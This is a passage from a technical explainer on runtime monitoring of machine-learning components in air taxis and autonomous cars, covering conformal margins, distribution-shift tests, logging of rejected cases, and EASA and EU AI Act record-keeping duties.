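3. Compare this result with a margin based on the errors of earlier predictions, and raise an alarm if it is smaller. With a margin of 0.20 m, the monitor raises an alarm.
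4. Adjust the margin after each step. If the actual clearance was worse than the margin allowed for, later margins tend to grow. Otherwise they tend to shrink slightly.

This adjustment is called *adaptive conformal prediction*. The monitor chooses a margin that covers all but a share δₜ of past errors and updates that share with

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

where eₜ is 1 if the last margin was too small and 0 if it was sufficient. Lin and colleagues set the target δ to 0.1 and γ to 0.005. Each failure lowers δₜ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so the two balance when one margin in ten fails. This holds in the long run even if conditions change.

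Larger margins cause more false alarms, so the team also saved the cases with large prediction errors and trained additional predictors on them. At runtime, the monitor uses the predictor whose training data best match the current movements.

They tested the method on a small simulated car that drives through corridors using laser measurements, and on a simulated race car among other vehicles. The table shows the most severe changes in conditions. The warning time is in steps, with a maximum of five:

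| Test and method | Violations predicted | Alarms that were right | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 5 of 21 laser rays missing: prediction only | 48% | 100% | 2.91 |
| With adaptive margin | 56% | 92% | 3.11 |
| With margin and additional training | 94% | 76% | 4.75 |
| Corridor, noisy laser: prediction only | 79% | 97% | 4.02 |
| With adaptive margin | 96% | 61% | 4.80 |
| With margin and additional training | 98% | 79% | 4.89 |
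| Race track, 5 other vehicles: prediction only | 82% | 71% | 4.16 |
| With adaptive margin | 97% | 54% | 4.88 |
| With margin and additional training | 98% | 59% | 4.93 |

With missing laser rays, the adaptive margin helped little, and most of the improvement came from the additional training. That training requires data from the changed conditions, so the monitor would predict 56% of violations when a car first encounters the fault. On the race track, about four alarms in ten were false even after training. The comparison also includes no detector of unfamiliar inputs, so the evidence that this approach is better than such a detector comes mainly from the cart and pole.

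With the team's settings, the method guarantees only that the share of margins that fail over T steps is at most 0.1 + 21/T. That limit is 20.5% over 200 steps, the maximum length of a corridor run. It applies to an average, so the failures could all occur at the same sharp corner.

Most importantly, the monitor needs the true positions of the car and all obstacles, which Lin and colleagues assume it has without error. If the car's perception never detects the vehicle ahead, as happened in some of the FSD crashes, the monitor's prediction leaves that vehicle out and shows a clear road. This kind of monitor can show whether a control error is about to become dangerous, but the system still needs another monitor for its perception.

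### Shared failures and provoked rejections

A monitor and a model that rely on the same sensor can fail together. Suppose the model fails in one case in 1,000 and the monitor in one in 100. Both fail in one case in 100,000 if their failures are unrelated, but could both fail in as many as one in 1,000 if the same faults disable them.

The air-taxi demonstrator is partly protected against this because its checks on height, speed and position do not depend on the camera, although its image checks do. If the camera froze on a sharp picture of an empty pad, the brightness and edges would stay normal and the detector would keep finding nobody. The monitor and the detector also share a computer, so a crash could stop both. A switch should therefore treat a missing output from the monitor as a rejection.

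EASA expects developers to show that their protective measures are independent of each other. On this point, Torens and colleagues find a major gap in ASTM F3269, which lacks guidance on how the architecture fits into the established process for developing and certifying aircraft systems.

Even a monitor that works perfectly can be used to disrupt the service. Torens and colleagues, prompted by their reviewers, point out that frequent false detections of people, or false detections at several landing sites at once, could amount to a denial-of-service attack. They used mannequins in their own flight tests, which suggests that such an attack would need little equipment. An attacker could also provoke rejections by, for instance, shining a bright light into the camera until the image is overexposed. The monitor would be right to reject that image, but the aircraft could not land automatically.

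One blocked landing is not dangerous if the aircraft can hover, divert or hand over to a pilot. But if an attacker blocks several sites at once, many aircraft may need the same alternative site or few remote pilots while their batteries run down. Operators therefore have to plan enough spare landing sites, pilots and battery reserves to handle many rejections at once. Loosening the threshold would make rejections harder to provoke, but the monitor would accept more genuine errors.

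## Detecting a shift over many inputs

The counter on the air taxi's display covers 30 seconds, which is long enough to reveal a blinded camera, but a distribution shift can last for months while each input still looks ordinary.

Suppose a monitor rejects an image when its edge measure is more than 2.33 standard deviations below the training mean, which happens for 1% of familiar images. Dust on the lens then lowers the measure by half a standard deviation. The monitor now rejects 3.4% of images and accepts the rest, none of which would look suspicious to an engineer on its own. But the average of 100 independent images varies only a tenth as much as a single image, so that average lies five of its own standard deviations below the training mean.

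Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, explain why lasting faults matter. Because engineers design critical systems so that no single failure causes an accident, one wrong output is usually harmless. But the longer the model keeps failing, the more likely another part of the system is to fail at the same time.

### Tracking the rejection rate

The simplest test for a shift uses only the monitor's decisions:

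1. Measure the rejection rate p on held-back data from normal operation.
2. Count the rejections among the next n inputs.
3. Compare the count with the expected number, np. If the inputs are independent, its standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)).
4. Investigate if the count is more than, for example, three standard deviations away in either direction.

With γ = 2, the on-off pattern monitor for handwritten digits rejected 0.6% of images. At that rate, 10,000 inputs should produce about 60 rejections, with a standard deviation of about 7.7. If the monitor rejects 90, the count is almost four standard deviations above the expected number, which would rarely happen by chance.

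If the 10,000 inputs are video frames in runs of 15 near-copies, and the monitor accepts or rejects each run as a whole, they amount to only about 667 independent observations. The expected number of rejected runs is 4, with a standard deviation of 2. Ninety rejected frames make up 6 rejected runs, which is one standard deviation above expected and no reason for concern.

The baseline is uncertain too. If developers measured it on another 10,000 independent inputs, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 11, so 30 extra rejections are less than three standard deviations.

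A fall in the rejection rate can also be a warning, since a frozen camera may produce no rejections. This test's main weakness is that it responds only to changes that move inputs across the monitor's threshold.

### Comparing recent inputs with a reference

Developers can detect smaller changes by comparing the measured values themselves. The *empirical distribution function* F(x) is the share of a dataset's values that are at most x. To compare two datasets, the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance* takes the largest gap between their functions:

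D = max |F_reference(x) − F_recent(x)|

If 30% of the reference images have an edge measure of at most 0.2, but 50% of the recent ones do, the gap at that point is 0.2. The dusty lens produces a largest gap of about 0.20 if the measure is normally distributed. With a very large reference set and no shift, 100 independent images would produce a largest gap above 0.136 5% of the time.

*SafeML*, which Aslansefat and colleagues published in 2020, builds a monitor from such distances:

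1. During training, store the distribution function of each input feature for each class.
2. In operation, collect inputs in a buffer and sort them by the class that the model predicts, since their true classes are unknown.
3. When the buffer holds enough inputs, calculate the distance for each feature and class.
4. Keep using the model if the distances are small. If they are slightly above the threshold, collect more data. If they are far above it, switch to a fallback or call a human.

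Other distances emphasise different changes. The Kuiper distance adds the largest gap in each direction, the Wasserstein distance is the area between the two curves, and the Anderson–Darling distance gives more weight to the tails. Developers can apply any of them to activations or outputs as well as inputs. But comparing one feature at a time can miss a change in how features combine.

Aslansefat and colleagues also used the distances to estimate a classifier's accuracy. On one artificial dataset, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimates for four of five classifiers were within seven percentage points of each classifier's lowest accuracy in ten rounds of testing. The fifth, a linear classifier unsuited to the task, had an accuracy as low as 51%, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate was 77%, and the estimate from a combination of two other distances was 99%. The distances describe the data and contain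 little information about how well the classifier has learned its task.

The original method left the user to choose the buffer size and the threshold. In *Keep your Distance* (2022), Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues calculated the buffer size with *power analysis*, which finds how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. For a classifier of driving styles in a simulator, this gave 91 samples. They added a margin and used 120 frames, or four seconds of driving. They started the threshold at the distance between misclassified test data and the training data, then raised it in small steps to find a good balance between correct and false alarms.

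The method worked for a moderate driving style but much worse for a dangerous one. The test was also easier than real operation, because it compared batches in which at least 80% of the frames were classified correctly with batches in which every frame was wrong. Standard power analysis also assumes independent samples. If the frames came in runs of 15 near-copies, 120 frames would be equivalent to only eight independent samples.

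### A test that developers can read at any time

A test's 5% false-alarm rate holds only if developers run the test once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. If they run it every week on new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks is 64%.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show that repeated checks also cause too many false alarms when each check adds new data to the old. They recalculated a standard confidence bound as data arrived, and its false-alarm rate soon exceeded the intended 10%. Dividing the permitted 10% among all the checks prevents this, but the test then detects real changes more slowly because the division ignores how much data successive checks share.

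A *sequential test* avoids both problems. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain one kind, the *conformal test martingale*, as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed:

1. Give each new input a score for how unusual it is, and let p be the share of scores in a reference set that are at least as high, counting the new score itself and breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
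2. Start with a wealth of 1 and multiply it by 1.5 − p after each input. Unusual inputs have a small p and increase the wealth, while very ordinary ones reduce it.
3. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches a chosen limit c.

If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the bets have no expected profit. The probability that the wealth will *ever* reach c is then at most 1/c, however often developers check it. With c = 100, the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole lifetime is at most 1%. If a shift makes p about 0.2 for every input, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.3 with each input and passes 100 after 18 inputs. Prinster and colleagues spread the wealth over several betting strategies, including bets on large values of p.

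The guarantee holds only if the order of the inputs makes no difference, which is not true of video. A slightly unusual scene that lasts 15 frames, each with p = 0.2, would multiply the wealth by 51. The monitor should therefore place one bet per scene.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

Whether a shift matters depends on how it affects the model's errors. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patient records. If a hospital begins to treat more young adults, the shift is harmless because they are well represented in the training data and easier to predict. Harmful shifts include an influx of patients much older than those in the training data, or a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children.

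Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test the error rate directly:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled data from before deployment and calculate an upper bound U on the true rate.
2. As labels arrive in operation, calculate a lower bound L on the average error rate so far, using a method that remains valid at every step.
3. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε, where ε is the increase that developers are willing to tolerate.

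In their simulations with 1,000 labelled examples, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. If the measured rate is 10% and the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm goes off when L exceeds 17.5%, so a model whose error rate had risen to 16% would probably never trigger it.

The test gave some unexpected results on images. For a network trained on handwritten digits, moving the digit within the picture was consistently harmful, although to a person it is perhaps the mildest of the corruptions tested. For a CIFAR-10 classifier that outputs a set of possible labels, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently made the sets miss the correct label more often than the tolerance allowed.

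Because L covers the whole period since deployment, a long period with few errors delays the alarm. Suppose the error rate is 10% for the first 100,000 inputs and then jumps to 30%. The average passes 15% only after about 33,000 more inputs. To shorten this delay, developers can start a new test at every step and respond to the first alarm from any of them. This no longer limits the probability of ever having a false alarm, but it guarantees a minimum average time until one. Larger increases take less time to detect, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method.

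WATCH, a system by Prinster and colleagues, tries to adapt to a shift before it raises an alarm. Its main test, which needs true labels, checks whether the model's errors are surprising. A second test uses only the inputs. When the second test finds a shift, WATCH gives more weight to the reference examples that resemble the new inputs, and it raises an alarm if the errors are still surprising after this correction. An alarm without any detected change in the inputs suggests that the correct labels have changed, as with the new microbe. The researchers had to add to their theory an assumption missing from earlier versions, though they say the experiments are unaffected.

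### Estimating lost accuracy without labels

Labels may arrive months late or not at all. Developers can then estimate the error rate only by assuming something about the shift.

The usual approach is to reweight old results. Suppose a detector was wrong on 5% of daytime images and 20% of night images, and 90% of the test images were taken in the daytime. Its overall error rate was 6.5%. If half the images in operation are taken at night, the estimate rises to 12.5%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that such methods commonly assume that only the mix of inputs has changed. If the camera has also developed a fault that affects night images, the estimate may be far too low.

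Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error. They use labelled data to choose a threshold, and flag any input whose predicted error exceeds it. Suppose the second model correctly flags 6% of inputs in this data as large errors and wrongly flags another 2%. If it later flags 13% of inputs, the method subtracts the 2 points for false flags and estimates that flagged large errors have risen from 6% to 11% of inputs. It raises an alarm if the increase exceeds a set tolerance plus margins for chance variation.

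The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the share of false flags does not rise in operation. In the example, if the extra 5 points came entirely from inputs that the model handled correctly, the alarm would be false. The method can also miss a shift that causes errors on inputs the second model scores as easy.

On four datasets with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% false alarms. The two methods' results are not fully comparable, because harmful shifts were defined separately for each method, using its own results with true labels. The method worked well even though the second model explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors. That model doesn't have to predict the size of errors well, as long as it mostly ranks large errors above small ones.

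Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained income classifiers on census data from one US state in 2014 and applied them to data from other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

Later methods have varied the assumption:

- *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports a detection power of 0.848 for its method and about 0.14 for the others. This was with linear models and shifts in only some of the input variables.
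- *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the proportions of labels in the training data as a reference. Most of its estimates were within 0.1 of the true error rate. That is too coarse to tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one, and the method could presumably mislead if the real proportions changed.
- *Suitability Filter* (2025) tests only whether accuracy has fallen compared with a labelled test set, without estimating the accuracy itself.

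No method of this kind can detect a change that affects only the correct labels, because the inputs and the model's outputs look the same as before.

A small number of true labels removes much of this difficulty. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have another model label the bulk of the data and use the true labels to correct its mistakes. In the simplest version:

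estimated error = error on unlabelled inputs, by the model's labels + (true error on labelled inputs − error on the same inputs, by the model's labels)

Suppose the labelling model's answers imply an error rate of 8% on 10,000 unlabelled inputs. On 200 inputs with true labels, they imply 7% but the real rate is 11%, which is 4 points higher. Adding those 4 points to the 8% gives an estimate of 12%. A poor labelling model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, so the limit on false alarms holds however good or bad that model is. The labelled inputs must be a random sample of current traffic, so labelling only rejected cases would bias the correction.

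### Present, recent and predicted behaviour

A single time window cannot suit every fault. Kaakai and Raffi propose combining three monitors. The first checks whether the current input or output is within its limits, the second looks for patterns such as oscillation over the recent past, and the third projects the trend forward to warn of a violation before it happens.

They had results only for the first, on a model that inspects welds in a Renault factory. An independent laboratory tested the blur and brightness checks on 11,000 images. The checks found 90% to 100% of the clearly degraded images, but between 21% and 32% of the alarms were false.

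*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) forecasts a safety measure, such as distance to an obstacle, from the model's past outputs and its operating conditions. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) provides a formal language for combining past observations with several predicted futures. The past observations determine which requirements apply now, and the monitor discards the predicted futures that would break them. For example, a designer could require that a car be able to stop within 30 m if the monitor has rejected three of the last ten images. The car would then choose only among manoeuvres that meet this limit. The framework can check a prediction against a rule, but its conclusion may be wrong if the prediction is wrong.

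### Seasons, moving references and small groups

A shift detector with reference data recorded in July will raise an alarm in December, when the sun is low and shadows are long, even if the model still performs well. Reference data covering the whole year avoids this, but the detector may then miss a fault that makes July images look like December ones. Comparing each month with the same month of the previous year is better, though collecting the data takes a year. Developers also can't assume that a seasonal change is harmless just because it is regular. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that a flu season changes how many patients are ill, and that mutations may change the symptoms too.

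Some developers update the reference as new data arrive. If dust lowers the edge measure by a tenth of a standard deviation every week, comparing each week with the one before gives a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of about 0.04, which is easy to mistake for chance. After 20 weeks the measure has fallen by two standard deviations, and its distance from the original reference is 0.68. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), suggest recalibrating monitors at set intervals using recorded data. This keeps the thresholds current but could also cause the monitor to treat a slow fault as normal. To guard against this, developers can keep the original reference as a second comparison and add only data whose labels someone has checked.

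A large change in a small group can have little effect on the average. If cyclists appear in 1% of images and the error rate on those images jumps from 5% to 50%, the overall rate rises by only 0.45 percentage points, far below a tolerance of 5 points.

Amoukou and colleagues tested a related case on photographs of celebrities, with a classifier that did badly on blond men. Their method detected a shift towards photographs of blond men, but within a few steps of the start of the shift, nearly every new photograph showed one. In operation, such a group might stay at 1% of the inputs.

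Testing each group separately helps, but each test has to be stricter. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% across 20 groups, developers can allow each test only a 0.25% chance. A group that supplies 1% of the inputs also takes 100 times as long as the full stream to provide the same amount of data, and developers have to identify the group beforehand.

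## What to record about rejected cases

When an air taxi's monitor rejects an image, the next image replaces it 0.07 s later. Unless the system saves the rejected image, nobody can find out afterwards whether someone was standing on the pad. Developers therefore have to decide before deployment what the system will save.

### A record of one rejection

The table shows a record that the German air-taxi demonstrator might have produced. The event and its values are fictional, but they fit the demonstrator's real limits.

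| Item | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | 14 May 2026, 10:42:07 to 10:42:11, pad 2 | Finding matching weather reports and flight data |
| Raw input | All camera images from 10:42:02 to 10:42:16 | Seeing what happened and testing new versions on it |
| Versions | Detector 3.1, monitor 1.4 | Repeating the decision exactly |
| Model output | No people found | Comparing it with the correct output |
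| Check that fired | Edges | Finding the likely cause |
| Score and threshold | 0.03, minimum 0.05 | Seeing how close the decision was |
| Other image properties | Brightness 0.52, saturation 0.20, entropy 0.84 | Looking for unusual combinations |
| Operating conditions | Height 42 m, speed 4 m/s, camera angle 3°, inside the geofence | Comparing rejections under similar conditions |
| Fallback | Warning light, pilot aborted the landing after 4 s | Checking that the response came in time |
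| Outcome | Landed on pad 1, mechanic found oil on the lens | Weighing the benefit of the rejection against its cost |
| Correct output | Blank | Separating caught errors from false alarms |

The saved images have to be the ones the detector received. On the demonstrator, Torens and colleagues drew the detector's boxes and the monitoring results onto each image, then compressed the images into a video stream for the ground station. A recording of that stream would be a poor substitute for the raw input, because compression can remove fine detail and so change the edge measure, and a new detector would be tested on images that already have boxes drawn around people.

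The five seconds before the rejection show whether the blur came suddenly or built up, and whether anyone was walking towards the pad. The five seconds after show whether the blur cleared by itself.

Each record needs its own version numbers, because the active model can change during a flight. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes a taxiing aircraft with two neural networks for the same task. If one fails to meet its requirements, the monitor can switch to the other. *Record-keeping*, a guide to the EU's AI Act, also recommends unique identifiers for the datasets and training run behind each model, so that developers can trace a bad output back to the data.

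When monitors run in series, an early rejection prevents the later checks from running. The record should mark those checks as "not run", since a reader could mistake a blank for an acceptance.

The system cannot fill in the correct output itself. He and Schumann note that the signals their monitor uses come from the system and cannot contain the true values. A person has to add the correct output later, or developers have to get it from a more reliable source.

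### Errors that the monitor missed

A log of rejections contains the errors that the monitor caught and its false alarms, but not the errors it missed, because it accepted those outputs. If Dario and colleagues had kept only the rejected images from their runway test, they would have had 215 caught errors and 688 false alarms, but no record of the 232 errors that passed all three monitors.

The remedy is to record a random sample of accepted cases too. A camera that takes 15 images a second produces 54,000 an hour. If the monitor rejects 1% of them, the rejection log contains 540 and the other 53,460 are not recorded. Suppose the system also saves 3,000 accepted images at random, and people who check them find no errors. If the cases are independent, the 3/n rule used earlier for thresholds lets developers say with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted outputs is below about 0.1%,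 which still allows up to about 53 accepted errors an hour.

If all 3,000 images came from one hour, they would be about 1.2 s apart on average and would not be independent. Ten images from each of 300 flights would be better, but if the detector tends to be right or wrong throughout a flight, these amount to only 300 independent cases, and the bound rises to 1%. One image from each of 3,000 flights would come closest to independence.

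Torens and colleagues labelled a random sample of all their images, so they could count the mannequins that their detector missed inside its limits. A sample of only rejected images would not have contained those misses.

Developers may want to save a larger share of the accepted cases close to the threshold, where errors are often more common. They can do this if they record the rate and correct for it. Suppose 3,460 of the accepted images are close to the threshold, and the system saves half of them and one in 50 of the other 50,000. Checking finds 40 errors among the 1,730 images saved from the first group and 2 among the 1,000 from the second. The estimated total is 40 × 2 + 2 × 50 = 180 errors, or 0.34% of accepted images. Without the correction, 42 errors in 2,730 images would suggest a rate of 1.5%.

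Some errors that the monitor misses leave other traces. For example, a pilot might abort a landing because someone is on the pad, although the detector found nobody and the monitor accepted its output. The system should save such cases. Developers have to keep them separate from the random sample when they estimate the error rate, because pilots will not notice every error and will probably notice obvious ones most often.

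### Saving images on a trigger

The demonstrator's detector takes images of 1,280 by 960 pixels. An uncompressed colour image of this size needs 3.7 MB, so an hour of video at 15 images per second needs about 199 GB. To avoid keeping all of it, the system can use a *ring buffer*, a block of memory that holds the last few seconds of video by overwriting the oldest image with the newest. When the monitor rejects an output, the system copies the buffer to permanent storage and keeps saving new images for a few seconds. A five-second buffer holds 75 images and takes up 276 MB.

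The storage this needs depends on whether rejections come in groups. If the 540 rejections in an hour form 18 episodes of two seconds each, the system saves 12 seconds per episode, for a total of 3,240 images, or 6% of the hour. If the rejections are scattered at random, the windows around them cover about 78% of the hour. The system then needs to use shorter windows or save full windows for only a random share of isolated rejections.

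A five-second buffer also misses the start of a slow fault, such as dust that collects over weeks. A continuous log of the scores, decisions and operating conditions for every image can cover this longer period, and at 200 bytes per image it takes up only about 11 MB per hour. Developers can use it to track the rejection rate and calculate how many more images a stricter threshold would have rejected. If the log contains only rejections, they can calculate the effect of looser thresholds but not stricter ones.

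### Near-copies and stored features

Most of the images in a saved window look alike, so the system can drop an image that differs too little from the last one it kept, for instance if their feature vectors are close. It should record how many images each saved one represents, or the counts will be wrong. It should keep both images whenever the output or the monitor's decision changes between them. If a detector finds a person in one image and not in a near-copy taken 0.07 s later, the pair shows which small difference was enough to cause an error.

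Storing features in place of images saves far more space. A vector of 384 numbers needs about 1.5 kB, and the image takes 2,400 times as much. Developers can use the vector to measure distances from the training data and to test for a distribution shift. But nobody can tell from the features whether someone was on the pad, so developers can't label the case. They also can't run a new model on it, because the new model needs the image. And if the network did not respond to what was unusual, such as the orientation of an overturned truck, the features may not contain it either. Features therefore work best alongside a smaller number of complete images.

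Transmission requires a similar choice. The 3,240 images from the 18 episodes total 12 GB, which would take 2 hours and 40 minutes to send over a 10-megabit-per-second link. The aircraft can send the numbers during the flight and the images after landing. An aircraft that crashes may never send the images, so accident investigators need a different recorder.

### Personal data and tampering

Images of a landing pad or street can show identifiable people, and a record of the fallback describes what a particular pilot did. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the collection of personal data to what its purpose requires and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. Developers therefore need to state why they chose the length of each recording window and each retention period.

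Blurring faces protects the people in the images, but a person detector might behave differently on the blurred versions. One compromise is to keep the originals for a short time, with access limited to a few people, and to keep blurred copies for longer. Features can also identify people, since a recognisable image can sometimes be reconstructed from them.

The log also needs protection from the people who keep it, because a manufacturer or operator may have an interest in removing evidence after an accident. A common method uses a *hash function* H, which turns any file into a short code that practically always changes when the file does. The system calculates a code for each record from the record itself and the previous code:

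hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters record 50, its code no longer matches, and neither do any of the later ones. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the system has to send the latest code regularly to someone independent. The method protects records only after the system has written them, so it can't show that a sensor reading was correct when it was recorded.

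Deleting an image to protect privacy would also break this chain if the codes depended on the image itself. Developers can avoid this by putting only the image's hash in the record. They can then delete the image when its retention period ends and still verify the rest of the log.

### Recording in aviation

EASA's 2024 guidance calls for the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after a flight, how the AI system behaved and interacted with its user. Recording should start automatically by the time the system starts and continue for as long as the system operates. A recorder that starts only when the monitor rejects something would not meet the guidance, but a continuous log of numbers with a ring buffer might.

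EASA distinguishes two uses of the data. For monitoring safety in everyday operation, the data should be sufficient to:

- detect deviations from the expected behaviour and determine their nature, time and severity
- reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during a deviation and, as far as possible, before it
- follow trends over longer periods.

An output that is wrong but accepted is also a deviation, so a log of rejections alone probably does not satisfy the first point. People entitled to the data should also get tools that convert it into a form they can analyse.

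Accident investigators should be able to use the data to reconstruct the inputs and outputs before the accident and identify any breakdown in cooperation between the system and its user. This may mean recording voice communications or images of the user at work, which adds to the personal data in the log. For accident investigation, an aircraft needs a crashworthy memory that keeps the data for long periods without power, but everyday monitoring does not require one. A single recorder can serve both purposes, and EASA often prefers a dedicated recorder outside the AI system.

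### Recording under the EU's AI Act

Unlike EASA's guidance, the AI Act is law. Article 12, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after sale, and monitoring its operation.

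Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Other laws, especially on personal data, can set a different period. Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the systems. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime.

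These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. An annotated copy of *Article 12* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A sepsis predictor sold as a medical device would probably belong to this group.

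Aircraft and cars have their own safety laws, so Articles 12 and 19 do not apply to them directly. Instead, the Act requires future rules under those laws to take into account its main requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's 2025 proposal responds to the section of the Act that contains Article 12, but the six-month minimum is in a different section.

### Legal duties and developers' needs

*Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, and that providers should choose it based on the risk assessment and the system's purpose. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act does list particular items. For other systems, the logging articles do not mention monitor scores or a random sample of accepted cases.

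| | AI Act | EASA's 2024 guidance | What developers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Events relevant to the stated purposes | Their sequence during deviations and before accidents | Raw images with seconds before and after |
| Monitor's scores and thresholds | Not named | Not named | For every input |
| Accepted cases | Not named | Enough data to detect deviations | A random sample with known sampling rates |
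| Retention | At least six months | Long enough to follow trends | At least a year for seasonal comparisons |

The legal minimum can be too short for detecting a shift. To compare this December with the last one, developers need records that are a year old. The numerical log is small enough to keep that long, since 1,000 hours of flying take up about 11 GB. Images take up more space and contain more personal data, so developers need a separate reason to keep them beyond six months.

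## Using the recorded cases in the next development cycle

A log of rejected cases makes later flights safer only if developers use it to change something before the next release. The National Academies consider this "outer loop" necessary for systems that keep meeting new kinds of object. When a new type of vehicle appears on the roads, for example, developers have to collect training and test data on it and retrain the perception model. They also have to change the planning software so that the car behaves properly around the vehicles it has learned to recognise.

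### From a log to a release

The work has eight steps:

1. Remove near-copies, so that each episode counts once.
2. Group the episodes by what they have in common, such as the site, the weather or the check that fired.
3. Have a person add the correct output, preferably without seeing the model's.
4. Find the cause of each group.
5. Choose a remedy.
6. Retrain the model, rebuild the monitor or change the operating limits.
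7. Test the result on data that played no part in the earlier steps.
8. Release the new version, and keep the old one ready in case it has to return.

Suppose an air-taxi operator's monitors reject 5,400 images in a month. Removing near-copies leaves 180 episodes. Of these, 70 involved a dirty lens, 50 involved low sun on wet concrete, and 40 involved people under umbrellas. The other 20 have nothing in common. The dirty lenses need cleaning, since retraining cannot restore detail that oil has removed from an image.

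Developers rarely have time for every group. *DriveFoundry* (2026), which describes a training loop for autonomous driving, defines the ideal value of a case as the expected improvement in driving after training on it. Nobody can calculate this beforehand, so its developers judge cases by how severe the failure was, how well the data cover the scene, how much models disagree about it and what labelling costs. By these criteria, the umbrella cases probably come before the wet concrete cases, because missing a person is worse than aborting a landing.

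### Matching the remedy to the finding

Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, built a loop in which a person labels rejected inputs and the label determines what happens next. It distinguishes three findings:

| Finding | Air-taxi example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of input | People under umbrellas | Collect examples, add a class if needed, and retrain |
| Error on a known kind | A missed person in dark clothes on asphalt | Retrain with more such examples |
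| False alarm | Low sun on wet concrete, where the detector was right | Change the monitor |

Retraining the detector on the wet concrete would do little good, because it already handles those images correctly.

### Active monitoring step by step

Lukina and colleagues call their method *active monitoring*. It works with an image classifier and a monitor that extends the box monitor from yes-or-no answers to distances:

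1. Developers run the training images through the network, reduce the activations of a late layer to their main directions of variation, and cluster them for each class.
2. For each new image, the monitor measures the distance from its activations to the nearest cluster of the predicted class.
3. If the distance exceeds the threshold, the monitor rejects the output and a person supplies the correct label. The labelled image joins the training data.
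4. If the label matches the network's prediction, the alarm was false. Once fewer than 90% of alarms are right, the system moves the cluster centres and raises the threshold.
5. If the label differs, the alarm was right. The system retrains a copy of the network when it has enough examples of a new class, or when measured accuracy falls below 95% of its original value. "Enough" normally means 5% of the average number of training images per class.
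6. The system rebuilds the monitor for the retrained copy and continues.

The distance from activations p to a cluster with centre c is

d = max |cᵢ − pᵢ| / rᵢ

where rᵢ is the radius of the box around the cluster in direction i. For a centre at (4, 2), radii of 2 and 1, and activations of (5, 4), the two ratios are 0.5 and 2, so the distance is 2. The threshold starts at 1, and after a false alarm it can rise to

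new threshold = old threshold + (d − old threshold) × s*/s

Here s is the number of stored images of the class, and s* is the number needed to learn a new class. With 6,000 stored images and s* = 300, a false alarm at a distance of 1.4 raises the threshold only from 1 to 1.02. But a newly learned class may have only 300 images. The same false alarm would then raise its threshold from 1 to 1.4, so a single odd image could make the monitor much less strict.

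Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Into the unknown*, an extended version of the work, tested the method on five public datasets. The networks initially knew about half the classes, and images of all classes then arrived in random order. The number of labels the monitor could request was limited to 5% of the dataset, or 10% for the handwritten letters and digits. The middle columns give the share of alarms that were right:

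| Dataset | Classes at start, end and in total | Distance | Boxes | Softmax | Random | Accuracy of retrained copy | Accuracy with full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 5, 10, 10 | 81% | 60% | 71% | 48% | 97% | 99% |
| Clothing | 5, 9, 10 | 74% | 54% | 70% | 50% | 79% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5, 10, 10 | 75% | 61% | 53% | 41% | 54% | 79% |
| Traffic signs | 22, 37, 43 | 67% | 70% | 75% | 29% | 87% | 88% |
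| Letters and digits | 24, 42, 47 | 81% | 71% | 69% | 39% | 71% | 86% |

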